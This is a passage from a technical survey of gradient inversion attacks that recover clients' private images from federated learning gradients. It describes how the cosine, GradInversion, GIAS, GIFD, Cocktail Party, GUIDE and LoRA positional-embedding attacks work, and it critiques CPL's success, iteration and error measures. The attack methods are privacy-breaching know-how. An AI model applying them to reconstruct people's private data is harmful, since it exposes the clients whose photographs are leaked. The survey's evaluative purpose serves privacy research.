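Here $x$ is the guess, with pixels $x_i$, $g(x)$ is its gradient at the shared weights, and $g^*$ is the gradient that the client sent. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) have a cosine similarity of 1, although the squared distance between them is 20.25. Geiping and colleagues argue that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model already fits the image,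 and that the information about the image's content is in the direction. Ignoring length matters most for trained networks, whose gradients are much shorter than those of untrained networks.

The last term, total variation (TV), adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. TV is small for a photograph of a clear sky and large for television static, so it acts as a simple image prior. Limiting pixel values to between 0 and 1 is a second, weaker prior, which would rule out the −0.6 in the one-pixel example.

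Geiping and colleagues also replaced the optimiser. L-BFGS relies on an estimate of how the slope changes, which for this objective amounts to a third derivative, and ReLU networks handle third derivatives poorly. They noticed that their search resembles the search for adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. They borrowed a technique from that field, keeping only the sign of the objective's slope for each pixel, and passed these signs to Adam, an optimiser that bases each step on running averages of past slopes. Because the averages can take values between minus one and one, the search can still settle on exact pixel values.

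They undid each change separately to see which mattered, testing on a trained ResNet-18 with ten CIFAR-10 images. The full attack reached a PSNR of 20.1. (A PSNR of 20 corresponds to an MSE of 0.01, and 10 to an MSE of 0.1.) Going back to L-BFGS reduced the score to 5.1, and going back to squared distance reduced it to 15.1. Removing the total variation prior lowered it by only 0.2, so the prior did almost nothing for these small images.

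The old attack, which minimizes squared distance with L-BFGS, did better on the small, smooth, untrained network that suited it, scoring 46.3 against 18.0 for the new cosine attack. On an untrained ResNet, the cosine attack scored 19.8 and the old attack 10.3, even though the old attack had 16 fresh starts per image. The cosine attack also scored higher on a trained ResNet.

Geiping and colleagues then tried to reconstruct single ImageNet photographs from the gradients of a trained 152-layer network, using every thousandth image in the validation set. The results depended heavily on the picture. The attack clearly recovered two photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, but almost nothing usable from one of a black swan. A snake and a gecko each appeared twice in their reconstructions, and few animals were in their original positions. Colours shifted towards those typical of the class, giving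 a capercaillie bluer feathers. Some details of a recognisable animal in such a reconstruction may therefore come from the network's training data and not from the client's photograph.

Geiping and colleagues' best-known result is an attack on a gradient averaged over 100 CIFAR-100 images, each 32 × 32 pixels. They displayed the five most recognisable reconstructions, and most of the other 95 were unrecognisable. This is good evidence that averaging doesn't protect everyone in a large batch, but weaker evidence that an attacker would benefit, because someone without the originals would have to judge which reconstructions were accurate.

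### Batch statistics and agreement between runs, 2021

For a 32 × 32 image, the gradient often has more entries than the image has pixels. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the attacker must recover that many for every image in a batch. Later attacks therefore rely on stronger priors, each of which requires the attacker to know something more.

Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021), in *See through Gradients*, presented GradInversion, which uses batch-normalisation statistics. If the attacker knows these averages and variances for the private batch, the guessed images should reproduce them at every layer $l$. The attack adds a penalty for any mismatch:

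$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{BN}}(\hat x) = \sum_l \lVert \mu_l(\hat x) - \mu_l \rVert_2 + \sum_l \lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat x) - \sigma_l^2 \rVert_2 .$$

GradInversion's other prior comes from running eight searches together. Convolutional networks respond to an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the image, so each random start tends to put the object in a slightly different place. GradInversion averages the eight images, aligns each one to the average, averages the aligned images, and penalises any search whose image differs from this second average.

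Before the search, the attack estimates the labels. For each class, it takes the most negative entry in that class's part of the last layer's gradient, then picks the classes with the lowest values. These estimates were correct for 98.8 per cent of labels in batches of 64 training images, but the method assumes that no two images in the batch share a label.

The tests used a ResNet-50 that already classified ImageNet well, with 20,000 attack iterations per batch. For batches of eight, GradInversion scored a PSNR of 12.9, compared with 11.7 for the cosine attack, 10.3 for Zhu and colleagues' attack and 10.0 for the random noise the search starts from. These scores are close to that of noise, but any shift in position lowers PSNR. The gain was larger on LPIPS, a distance computed with a neural network's features (0 means identical), which fell from 0.75 for the cosine attack to 0.48 for GradInversion.

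Much of the gain came from using the exact statistics of the private batch. When Yin and colleagues instead used the averages stored in the network, which any server has, PSNR fell to 11.2, below the cosine attack's score, and LPIPS rose to 0.63. They also found that squared distance worked better than cosine similarity, while Geiping and colleagues had found the opposite. Which measure works better evidently depends on the rest of the attack.

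In Yin and colleagues' experiments with batches of 48, about 28 per cent of the reconstructions were closer to their own original than to any other image in the dataset. The share nearly doubled when a batch contained only photographs that produced unusually large gradients. These results are weaker than their conclusion that an attacker can recover all the individual images with high fidelity.

### Searching among realistic pictures, 2021 to 2023

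A generative adversarial network, or GAN, contains a generator that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a realistic picture. An attacker with a suitable generator can search over codes instead of pixels, which leaves fewer values to find. A small generator may take 100 numbers and a large one 8,192, while a 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values. Most pixel patterns that match the gradient are not realistic pictures, and searching over codes excludes them.

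It also rules out real photographs that it can't draw. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, deal with this in two stages. Their attack, GIAS, first finds the best latent code. It then holds the code fixed and adjusts the generator's own weights until the picture matches the gradient more closely. Jeon and colleagues tried different kinds of prior knowledge on the same task, batches of four ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and an untrained ResNet-18:

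| Search | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with total variation | 13.78 | 0.438 |
| Latent code of a trained generator | 14.27 | 0.323 |
| Weights of an untrained generator | 14.70 | 0.512 |
| Latent code, then weights (GIAS) | 15.58 | 0.302 |
| Pixels, with the batch's own statistics | 15.52 | 0.365 |
| GIAS with the batch's own statistics | 16.31 | 0.286 |

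A trained generator helped about as much as the exact batch statistics, and it is easier to obtain because training it requires only pictures like the client's, not statistics from the private batch. The generator in the third row had not been trained on any photographs, yet PSNR still improved. Its structure alone seems to favour picture-like outputs, although LPIPS was worse than with a plain pixel search. GIAS was also less affected by averaging, and its PSNR for a batch of 32 was about the same as the pixel search's for a batch of four.

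The server may not need a public collection of similar pictures. Jeon and colleagues trained a small generator only on gradients, sent by 200 simulated clients over four rounds, until it produced plausible 32 × 32 faces. This generator gave better reconstructions than one trained on the wrong kind of picture. A search over the latent code alone failed completely on faces when the generator had been trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

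How closely the reconstruction matches the original image depends on what the attacker adjusts. *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (2022) introduced GGL, which searches only the latent code of a pretrained GAN, and tested it on two image datasets, chiefly against clients that degrade their gradients before sending them. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, classify such attacks as producing sharp pictures that are not the original inputs. For example, the reconstruction may show a different dog of the same breed as the client's. Attacks that adjust the generator's weights can recover the original, but Guo and colleagues found that they depend on sigmoid activations in the attacked network, which few modern image networks use.

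*GIFD* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts with the latent code, then moves through the generator layer by layer, adjusting the intermediate values that will become the image. Each layer gives the search more freedom, so the attack keeps the values within a small distance of where the previous layer left them. It returns the image from whichever layer matched the gradient best, though Fang and colleagues concede that a closer match doesn't always mean a better image. Unlike GIAS, GIFD doesn't have to adapt a separate generator to every image.

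They tested the attack on 64 × 64 images and an untrained ResNet-18, using ready-made generators for ImageNet photographs and for faces. They report pixel-level recovery and better results than earlier attacks, including for pictures in a different style from the generator's training data. But they observe that attackers on real systems rarely have known labels, batch statistics or knowledge of the private data, and that attacks are much less effective without some of these.

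### Attacks since 2025

The 2019 to 2023 attacks now serve mostly as baselines and building blocks. One building block is the Cocktail Party Attack (Kariyappa et al., 2023). In a fully connected layer, the gradient for each neuron's weights is a different mixture of the batch's inputs, much as each microphone at a party records a different mixture of voices. The attack separates the mixtures with a statistical method that looks for independent sources. In a convolutional network, the separated signals are the activations entering the first fully connected layer, so the attack must then search for an image that produces each set of activations. Because it searches for one image at a time, batch size matters much less.

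*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) cleans up an attack's reconstructions with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise step by step. The attacker runs the attack on gradients computed from their own photographs, which gives pairs of flawed reconstructions and originals. They train a denoiser on 106,008 such pairs to undo the particular damage this attack does, then apply it to the reconstructions of the client's images. Carletti and colleagues used the Cocktail Party Attack on VGG-16, a network that ends in large fully connected layers, with 224 × 224 ImageNet photographs.

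For batches of 256, the denoiser raised PSNR from 12.35 to 14.78. The figures for batches of four were almost the same, 12.68 and 15.10. LPIPS got worse, from 0.48 to 0.54, while DreamSim, a newer learned distance designed to match human judgement more closely, improved from 0.60 to 0.44. Carletti and colleagues trust DreamSim because the denoised images look closer in content to the originals. The denoiser also reduced the computation the attack needed, since 2,000 iterations plus denoising gave a higher PSNR than the full 25,000 iterations without it.

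The attacker's photographs were unusually well suited to the attack because they came from ImageNet's validation set and the client's came from its test set, so both covered the same thousand categories. A denoiser also fills gaps with whatever is likely in its training data, which makes an image more convincing but not necessarily more accurate.

Other diffusion attacks use the model to steer the search. Carletti and colleagues point out that an earlier attack of this kind worked only on single images. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) guides the model with the leaked gradient and does not assume prior knowledge of the client's data distribution. It targets gradients to which the client has added noise, where a diffusion model has an advantage because it is built to remove noise.

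In FedAvg, the server receives only the sum of many local training steps. *NL-SME* (2025) describes a search for this setting that compares the update with gradients at two estimated states of the model. Each iteration of the attack computes two gradients, whereas a direct simulation would replay the client's whole local training. The tests used small images, from CIFAR-100 and a set of handwritten characters.

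Many federated systems no longer train whole networks. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), clients freeze a large pretrained network and train only small matrices added to it, so their gradients have far fewer entries. Guo and colleagues found that attackers could still recover low-resolution images from these gradients, but not ImageNet photographs.

Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, attacked LoRA in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. A list of numbers called a positional embedding marks each patch's place. These embeddings are usually frozen under LoRA, so clients send no gradient for them. Without those gradients, reconstructions often had the right patches in the wrong places. In their attack, the server adds trainable positional embeddings to every block after the first, and the clients' gradients for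 these reveal where the patches belong. The attack also uses GIAS and a generator trained on similar images.

| Images | Batch | PSNR, GIAS alone | PSNR, with added embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 1 | 15.77 | 25.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 4 | 12.10 | 20.97 |
| Cars, 64 × 64 | 1 | 9.04 | 20.78 |
| Celebrity faces, 128 × 128 | 1 | 11.71 | 19.54 |

The gains are large, but the single-image CIFAR-10 scores are averages over only ten clients, and the gains shrank at batch sizes of 16 and 32. When clients held 16 images and took several local steps, the added embeddings raised GIAS's score from about 11 to between 13.1 and 13.6. An attack without a generator or added embeddings scored about 14.0 in the same test.

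Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because the extra embeddings improve the model and the server sends no malicious weights. Under Geiping and colleagues' definition, such a server may not change the network's design to suit the attack, as this one does. By that standard the attacker is active, so the best results in the table don't come from passive search.

### How far passive search reaches at the end of 2026

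Guo and colleagues judge plain search to be the most practical type of attack, since it needs no generator or malicious server, but also find its results unsatisfactory. Gong and colleagues likewise wrote in March 2026 that such attacks often do well only with small batches and simple images. Guo and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the decline. It bounds the distance between the reconstructed and true batch by a term that shrinks as the search continues, plus

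$$\frac{\sqrt{2BCHW(\mu + L)}}{\mu}\,\kappa ,$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $CHW$ the number of values in an image, $\mu$ and $L$ measures of the objective's curvature, and $\kappa$ a limit on how much its slope varies between training rounds. The error bound thus grows with the square root of batch size and resolution.

The theorem explains less of the decline than it seems to, because the distance sums the errors over every pixel in the batch. It would grow at this rate even if the average error per pixel were the same in small and large batches. The proof also assumes that the search has only one local minimum, but the one-pixel example already has two. Experiments provide stronger evidence for the decline.

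*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, from November 2026, reports some of the newest results. Its attack deliberately uses no generator, batch statistics or similar photographs. It combines the cosine objective with the affine hull, a set of mixtures that must contain the private images. The soft version penalises guesses far from the hull, and the hard version searches only within it. For 128 colour images of 64 × 64 pixels, the hard version reduces about 1.6 million unknown values to 16,256. The attack applies the same constraint to the inputs of later fully connected layers.

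The target was a trained network of three fully connected layers. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the average LPIPS distances depended strikingly on the activation function:

| Attack | ReLU, batch 16 | ReLU, batch 128 | Leaky ReLU, batch 16 | Leaky ReLU, batch 128 | Leaky ReLU, batch 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine attack | 0.469 | 0.726 | 0.115 | 0.406 | 0.556 |
| Cocktail Party Attack | 0.156 | 0.275 | 0.156 | 0.274 | 0.394 |
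| Soft affine constraint | 0.186 | 0.664 | 0.054 | 0.092 | 0.331 |

Leaky ReLU lets a small part of each negative value through, so every neuron contributes to the gradient. With ordinary ReLU, at most ten neurons in the second layer were active, too few to determine the hull, and the constraint lost most of its benefit. *SPEAR* and the peeling attack, however, depend on ReLU's zeros, so subspace search extends the threat to networks that those exact attacks can't handle.

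The attack still tends to return one image twice and miss another. It does better when it assumes a larger batch than the real one. For batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images in the ReLU network, the soft affine attack's score improved from 0.161 to 0.034 when it assumed a batch of 32. The score counts only the best 16 outputs, so it reflects what an attacker would get only if the attacker can recognise and discard the bad ones.

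On VGG-16 and full-size ImageNet photographs, the same experiments compared only the recovered activations, not finished images. Without known labels, the Cocktail Party Attack did best for all batches from 32 to 256, and its activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.919 with the true ones. The subspace attacks beat it at batches of 16 and 32 when run with an assumed batch size larger than the true one, but they fell well behind from 64 up.

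Similar activations do not guarantee a good picture. Carletti and colleagues ran the Cocktail Party Attack through to finished images on the same type of network and got a PSNR of about 12.4. Most of the detail seems to disappear in the step back through the convolutional layers. The PSNR of 14.8 reached with GUIDE's denoiser, for 256 photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, is the strongest result for passive search at that scale among these attacks. The attacker needs many similar photographs and a target network with large fully connected layers, and the recovered pictures resemble the originals in content but not pixel by pixel.

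## Measuring success rate, iterations and reconstruction error

Scores such as PSNR and LPIPS measure the quality of a reconstructed image, but an attacker also needs to know how often the attack works and how much computing it takes. In 2020, Wei and colleagues proposed a framework that covers all of these and used it to compare their own attack with two earlier ones. They published enough detail for a reader to check the measures against each other, which shows that some are misleading.

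### Success, iterations and error

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images that the attack recovers:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of images recovered}}{\text{number of images attacked}} .$$

Wei and colleagues report separate success rates for content and labels because an attack can recover an image's label without reconstructing the image. Below, ASR means the content rate unless the text mentions labels.

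The success rate depends on what counts as recovery. Wei and colleagues use only the gradients, counting a search as successful when the distance between the guess's gradient and the client's gradient falls below a threshold. They found that a threshold of 0.0001 worked well on all four of their datasets. A search that hasn't reached the threshold after 300 attack iterations stops and counts as a failure. For a successful search, the number of attack iterations is how many it took to reach the threshold.

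An attacker can apply this rule because it needs only the two gradients. *On the Efficiency of Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (Tabassum, Chow and colleagues, 2024) instead counts an image as recovered if its structural similarity (SSIM) to the original is above 0.9. This is closer to what the person in the photo would care about, but computing it requires the original image, which a researcher has and an attacker does not.

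The error measures also need the original. For an original image $x$ and a reconstruction $\hat x$, each with $M$ pixel values, the mean squared error is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (x_i - \hat x_i)^2 .$$

Its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the pixels. Wei and colleagues describe their measure as a root mean square deviation, but their formula has no root. PSNR puts the same error on a logarithmic scale:

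$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{R^2}{\mathrm{MSE}} ,$$

where $R$ is the range of the pixel values, usually 1 or 255. With $R = 1$, an MSE of 0.1 gives a PSNR of 10 and an MSE of 0.0001 gives 40. The logarithm makes averages tricky. If an attack produces one image of each kind, the average PSNR is 25, but the PSNR of the average error is only 13. A few excellent reconstructions can therefore raise an average PSNR a lot.

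SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x, \hat x) = \frac{(2\mu_x \mu_{\hat x} + c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat x} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{\hat x}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\hat x}^2 + c_2)} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean pixel value, $\sigma^2$ the variance, and $\sigma_{x\hat x}$ the covariance, which is high when the two images are light and dark in the same places. The constants $c_1 = (0.01R)^2$ and $c_2 = (0.03R)^2$ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are close to zero. Software usually computes SSIM on small windows and averages the results.

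Suppose a strip of four pixels has the values (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8). One reconstruction is uniformly too bright, (0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9), and another merges neighbouring pixels, (0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7). Every pixel is off by 0.1 in both, so both have an MSE of 0.01 and a PSNR of 20 dB. The SSIM is 0.98 for the bright strip and 0.89 for the merged one. Under Tabassum and colleagues' rule, the bright strip counts as recovered and the merged one as a failure.

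The constants in SSIM matter in flat parts of an image. Suppose a patch of blank sky has no variance and its reconstruction has the right brightness plus faint noise with variance 0.0001. The patch scores 0.9 with the usual constants and 0 without them. The *CPL attack* code released by Wei and colleagues includes a notebook for attacking face images that sets the pixel range $R$ to 0 when it computes SSIM, which removes both constants. SSIM scores from different code are therefore not always comparable, even when the papers print the same formula.

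### The CPL attack and its two rivals

Client Privacy Leakage (CPL), the attack by Wei and colleagues, resembles the attack by Zhu and colleagues, with three changes. CPL reads the label from the gradient before the search starts, as Zhao and colleagues do. It adds a small penalty when the model's prediction for the guessed image differs from that label. It also starts the search from an image made by filling one quarter with random values and copying that quarter into the other three.

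The tests used handwritten digits, faces cropped to 32 × 32 pixels from photographs of 106 people, and the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. Wei and colleagues attacked 100 images from each dataset, with ten random seeds. They used a small convolutional network for the digits and faces and a ResNet-20 for the CIFAR images. Each gradient came from a single image. The table gives the mean number of attack iterations, followed by the attack success rate (ASR).

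| Images | CPL | Zhu and colleagues' attack | Cosine attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.3 (0.973) | 114.5 (0.754) | 6,725 (0.958) |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.8 (0.981) | 125 (0.85) | 6,813 (0.978) |
| Faces | 25 (1.0) | 69.2 (0.857) | 4,527 (0.974) |
| Digits | 11.5 (1.0) | 18.4 (0.686) | 3,265 (0.784) |

CPL succeeded most often and took the fewest iterations on every dataset. CPL and the cosine attack, which both determine the label before the search, identified every label correctly, while Zhu and colleagues' attack identified 94 to 96.5 per cent correctly.

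The lead over Zhu and colleagues' attack is far too large to be luck, but the lead of 1.5 percentage points over the cosine attack on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance. Some images are harder than others, so ten runs on the same image aren't independent. The cosine attack must also have run under a much higher limit, because its averages are far above the cap of 300.

The quality scores differ even less between the three attacks. On CIFAR-10 their SSIMs are 0.9985, 0.9982 and 0.9984. Wei and colleagues average these scores over successful reconstructions only, so an attack that perfectly recovered one image in a hundred would score as well as one that perfectly recovered all of them. ASR, in turn, doesn't measure how accurate the successful reconstructions are. In a test on census records about income, CPL and the cosine attack both had an ASR of 1, but the cosine attack's MSE was 27 times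 as high.

### Starting images and iteration caps

Wei and colleagues changed only the starting image and repeated the attack:

| Starting image | CIFAR-10 iterations | CIFAR-10 ASR | Faces iterations | Faces ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 91.1 | 0.871 | 71.1 | 0.86 |
| Pattern repeated 2 × 2 | 28.3 | 0.973 | 25 | 1.0 |
| Pattern repeated 4 × 4 | 24.8 | 0.976 | 18.6 | 0.997 |
| Dark | 34 | 0.99 | 34 | 1.0 |
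| Light | 52.3 | 1.0 | 50.8 | 1.0 |
| Red | 35.9 | 0.99 | 20.3 | 1.0 |
| Green | 77.5 | 0.96 | 28 | 1.0 |
| Blue | 79.1 | 0.96 | 42.1 | 1.0 |
| A real image from the training set | 23.2 | 1.0 | 13.3 | 1.0 |

Almost any regular starting image works better than noise. A real image works best, but an attacker would need inside knowledge to have one, and the finer pattern comes close on CIFAR-10 without that knowledge. A red start takes half as many iterations as a blue one, and the reason isn't obvious.

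The random-noise row also gives a rough idea of how stable these numbers are. In their test of iteration caps, Wei and colleagues report an ASR of 0.754 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on CIFAR-100 for CPL with a random start and the same cap of 300. The corresponding figures in this table are 0.871 and 1. Differences of about ten points between attacks in tables like these therefore deserve some suspicion.

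The iteration cap matters even more than the start. On CIFAR-100, the attack with a patterned start recovers nothing within 20 iterations, 12 per cent of images within 30, 85 per cent within 50, and 98.1 per cent within 100, after which a higher cap makes no difference. With a random start, it recovers nothing within 50 iterations, 23 per cent within 100, and 85 per cent within 300. A reader who saw only the results for a cap of 50 would conclude that random starts don't work, though at 300 they look only somewhat weaker.

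A cap also lowers the average number of iterations, because a search that would have needed 400 is left out of the average instead of raising it. On CIFAR-10, the successful searches from random starts took 67 to 272 iterations. The slowest finished just under the cap, so some of the failures probably needed only a few more iterations. Searches from patterned starts took 17 to 86, so the cap hardly affected them.

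Wei and colleagues also used CPL on images larger than 64 × 64 pixels, recovering faces at 128 × 128 and a chest X-ray at 512 × 512. For the larger images they doubled the number of filters in every convolutional layer, reasoning that the attack works because the model overfits its data. A simpler reason, based on Zhu and Blaschko's equation count, may be that more filters give more equations about the image. Because the attacked network changed along with the image size, the result doesn't show that large images are easy to recover from a given network. The attack worked with sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU activations, but ordinary ReLU prevented full reconstruction.

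### A theorem that needs a convex problem

Wei and colleagues back up their interest in starting images with a theorem about convergence:

$$f(x_T) - f(x^*) \le \frac{2L\,\lVert x_0 - x^* \rVert^2}{T} .$$

Here $f$ is the quantity the search minimises, $x_0$ is the starting image, $x^*$ is the best possible image, $T$ is the number of attack iterations, and $L$ is a limit on how quickly the slope of $f$ can change. Doubling the iterations halves the bound, and halving the distance between $x_0$ and $x^*$ cuts it to a quarter.

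The theorem is a standard result about gradient descent, and it holds only if $f$ is convex. For a convex function, the value halfway between two points is never higher than the average of the values at those points, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one. Wei and colleagues argue that convexity is "generally true" here, because the guessed image can be treated as a one-layer network without an activation function, with the fixed model weights as its input.

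The problem is not convex even in the earlier one-pixel example, where the search minimises $(x^2 - 0.36)^2$. Both 0.6 and −0.6 give zero, so a convex function would also have to be zero halfway between them, at 0, but the value there is about 0.13. Real networks are much more complicated. Wei and colleagues' own experiments are also evidence against convexity, since some random seeds led to a clear picture and others to noise, even with the right label. In a convex problem, every start would eventually reach the lowest value.

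The proof also assumes gradient descent with a fixed step size, whereas CPL uses L-BFGS. The theorem bounds only the difference between gradients, not between images.

The theorem also does not explain the main finding about starting images. A patterned start repeats the same random pixel values used in a noise start, so each individual pixel has the same distribution in both. The expected squared distance to any photograph is therefore the same, and so is the theorem's average bound. The patterned start probably helps for another reason, perhaps because its repeated structure suits convolutional filters. The experiments are decent evidence that starting images matter, and the theorem adds little to that evidence.

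### Counting the failures

The measures are most misleading when the batch size grows. Wei and colleagues tested CPL on face images at five batch sizes. The last column is an estimate from their figures, explained below.

| Batch size | ASR | Mean iterations | SSIM | Expected iterations per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 25 | 0.998 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 25.7 | 0.635 | 38 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 25.6 | 0.525 | 63 |
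| 8 | 0.76 | 26.1 | 0.456 | 121 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 25.7 | 0.401 | 2,033 |

The mean number of iterations is the same for 16 faces as for one, but it covers only successful attacks. At a batch size of 16, the attack fails 87 times out of 100, so the mean understates the computation an attacker needs.

Suppose each failure runs to the cap of 300 iterations. Out of 100 runs at a batch size of 16, 13 succeed after 25.7 iterations on average and 87 fail after 300. That is about 26,400 iterations for 13 successes. In general, the expected cost of one success is

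$$\text{mean iterations} + \frac{1 - \mathrm{ASR}}{\mathrm{ASR}} \times 300 .$$

At a batch size of 1 this gives 25 iterations, and at 16 it gives $25.7 + (0.87/0.13) \times 300 \approx 2{,}033$, a roughly eighty-fold increase that does not appear in the published iteration counts. If some images can never be recovered, the formula still holds as an average over many targets, but it is too optimistic for a single chosen victim, because retrying an unrecoverable image won't help.

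The estimate is based on runs rather than images, and at a batch size of 16 each run tries to reconstruct 16 images at once. If a successful run recovered all 16, the number of iterations per image would be much lower, but each iteration would process 16 images, so the computation per image wouldn't fall much.

The same correction widens CPL's advantage over Zhu and colleagues' attack. On digits, CPL averages 11.5 iterations per successful run and Zhu and colleagues' attack averages 18.4. Including the iterations spent on failed runs leaves CPL at 11.5 per success but raises the other attack to about 156. On CIFAR-10, the gap widens from 4-fold to almost 6-fold.

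In the SSIM column, successful attacks at a batch size of 8 average only 0.456, so at most about half of them could have reached 0.9. An ASR of 0.76 under the gradient rule would therefore be below 0.4 under Tabassum and colleagues' rule. The two rules give similar rates for single images. With Zhu and colleagues' attack, Wei and colleagues report an ASR of 0.686 on digits and 0.754 on CIFAR-10, and Tabassum and colleagues report 0.66 and 0.69, although they attacked different networks. With a batch, many different sets of images can produce nearly the same averaged gradient, so a close gradient match is much weaker evidence that the images were reconstructed accurately.

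*Codes for CPL attacks*, git-disl's GitHub README, states that CPL can attack batches of up to eight images as a whole. This is true by the gradient rule, but the reconstructed images are, on average, far from the originals.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, do not use a success rule, so every image counts toward the average. They ran the cosine attack on 50 CIFAR-10 images and reported the average and the best LPIPS to represent the typical and the worst-case leak. These were 0.19 and 0.02 for single images, and 0.45 and 0.18 for batches of 16. The best score is hard to interpret as a threat, because picking out the best reconstruction requires the originals. The CPL notebook has a similar flaw, since one cell saves every guess and then displays the one closest to the true image, which no attacker could do.

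### More local steps

Wei and colleagues also measured how quickly CPL weakens when the client takes several local steps before sharing. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for single-image attacks.

| Local steps | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.981 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.921 | 0.958 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.835 | 0.933 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |
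| 10 | 0.292 | 0.437 | 0.07 | 0 |

Ten local steps stop the attack on digits and nearly stop it on faces, but it still recovers more than 40% of CIFAR-100 photographs. Image quality also falls. For faces, the SSIM of successful reconstructions drops from 0.998 at one step to 0.898 at five and 0.41 at ten. Ten steps is few for FedAvg, but CPL treats the update as a single gradient, while later attacks simulate or approximate the local training. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well local steps protect against a stronger attacker.

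Mean iterations are again a poor measure of the computation the attack needs. For faces, they rise from 25 at one step to 94.2 at five, then stay between 94 and 99 up to ten steps, while the ASR falls from 0.97 to 0.07. With failures included, the expected number of iterations per successful reconstruction rises from about 104 at five steps to about 4,100 at ten.

The digit results show an inconsistency in how Wei and colleagues report iterations. They average over successful attacks, but when none succeed they enter the cap of 300 instead. At six local steps, the ASR is 0.06 and the mean is 96.5 iterations. At seven, the ASR is 0 and the reported mean is 300, although the attack has hardly changed. They also enter the cap in their tests with noise and pruning. A plot of the column would therefore show a sudden threefold increase in iterations where the last few successes disappear.

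### One iteration is not always one iteration

On CIFAR-10, CPL takes 28.3 iterations and the cosine attack takes 6,725, which is 238 times as many. These counts are not directly comparable, because the two attacks use different optimisers and the amount of computation per iteration differs.

The cosine attack uses Adam, which computes the guess's gradient and the slope of the objective once per iteration. The CPL notebook uses PyTorch's L-BFGS and counts each call to the optimiser's step function as one iteration. The notebook keeps the default settings, under which each call runs up to 20 inner iterations and evaluates the objective up to 25 times, according to the *LBFGS* documentation.

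CPL's 28.3 iterations may therefore contain up to 566 inner iterations, and the cap of 300 allows up to 6,000. Counting inner iterations, the cosine attack takes between 12 and 238 times as many iterations as CPL. The ratio is a range because L-BFGS ends a step early when the slope is nearly flat or the guess has almost stopped changing. The comparison with Zhu and colleagues' attack is fairer because that attack also uses L-BFGS.

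The released code includes a copy of the cosine attack, and the example command in its instructions starts the search 32 times for one image. Reporting only the iterations of the winning start would understate the total number of iterations by a factor of 32.

The cosine attack's figures have also changed. In their 2023 paper, Wei and colleagues compare the same three attacks again. The numbers for CPL and for Zhu and colleagues' attack are the same as in 2020, but those for the cosine attack are much better:

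| Images | Cosine attack, 2020 | Cosine attack, 2023 | CPL, both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6,725 (0.958) | 2,135 (0.985) | 28.3 (0.973) |
| Faces | 4,527 (0.974) | 1,826 (0.994) | 25 (1.0) |
| Digits | 3,265 (0.784) | 846 (1.0) | 11.5 (1.0) |

With the newer figures, CPL no longer has the highest ASR on CIFAR-10. Its advantage in iterations on that dataset falls to 75 to 1, or as little as 4 to 1 if every L-BFGS step used all 20 inner iterations. Wei and colleagues don't explain the change, which may come from a different version of the cosine attack's code or better settings. The 2020 comparison is weak evidence for anything beyond the claim that CPL needs fewer steps, and it isn't a reliable measure of the cosine attack's strength.

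The reported errors don't match either. In 2020, CPL's reported MSE on CIFAR-10 was 0.00022. In 2023, Wei and colleagues reported an RMSE of 0.094, which corresponds to an MSE of about 0.0088, 40 times as much. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the PSNR falls from 36.6 dB, where the copy is nearly indistinguishable from the original, to 20.5 dB, where the errors are easy to see. A change of pixel scale can't account for this, because it would multiply the RMSE by the same factor on both datasets, and the RMSE is about 6 times as high on CIFAR-10 but about 31 times as high on digits. The two papers report identical success rates and iteration counts, so the attack itself was presumably the same.

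The success rates for faces most likely describe attacks on an untrained network. Wei and colleagues give the accuracy of their face network as 0.695 in 2020, but the network in the notebook has random weights, is not trained before the attack, and classifies fewer than 1 per cent of test faces correctly. The 2023 paper attacks at the first step of federated training and cites the 2020 paper for the choice. The network therefore probably reached the accuracy of 0.695 later.

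### What an attack costs in time and money

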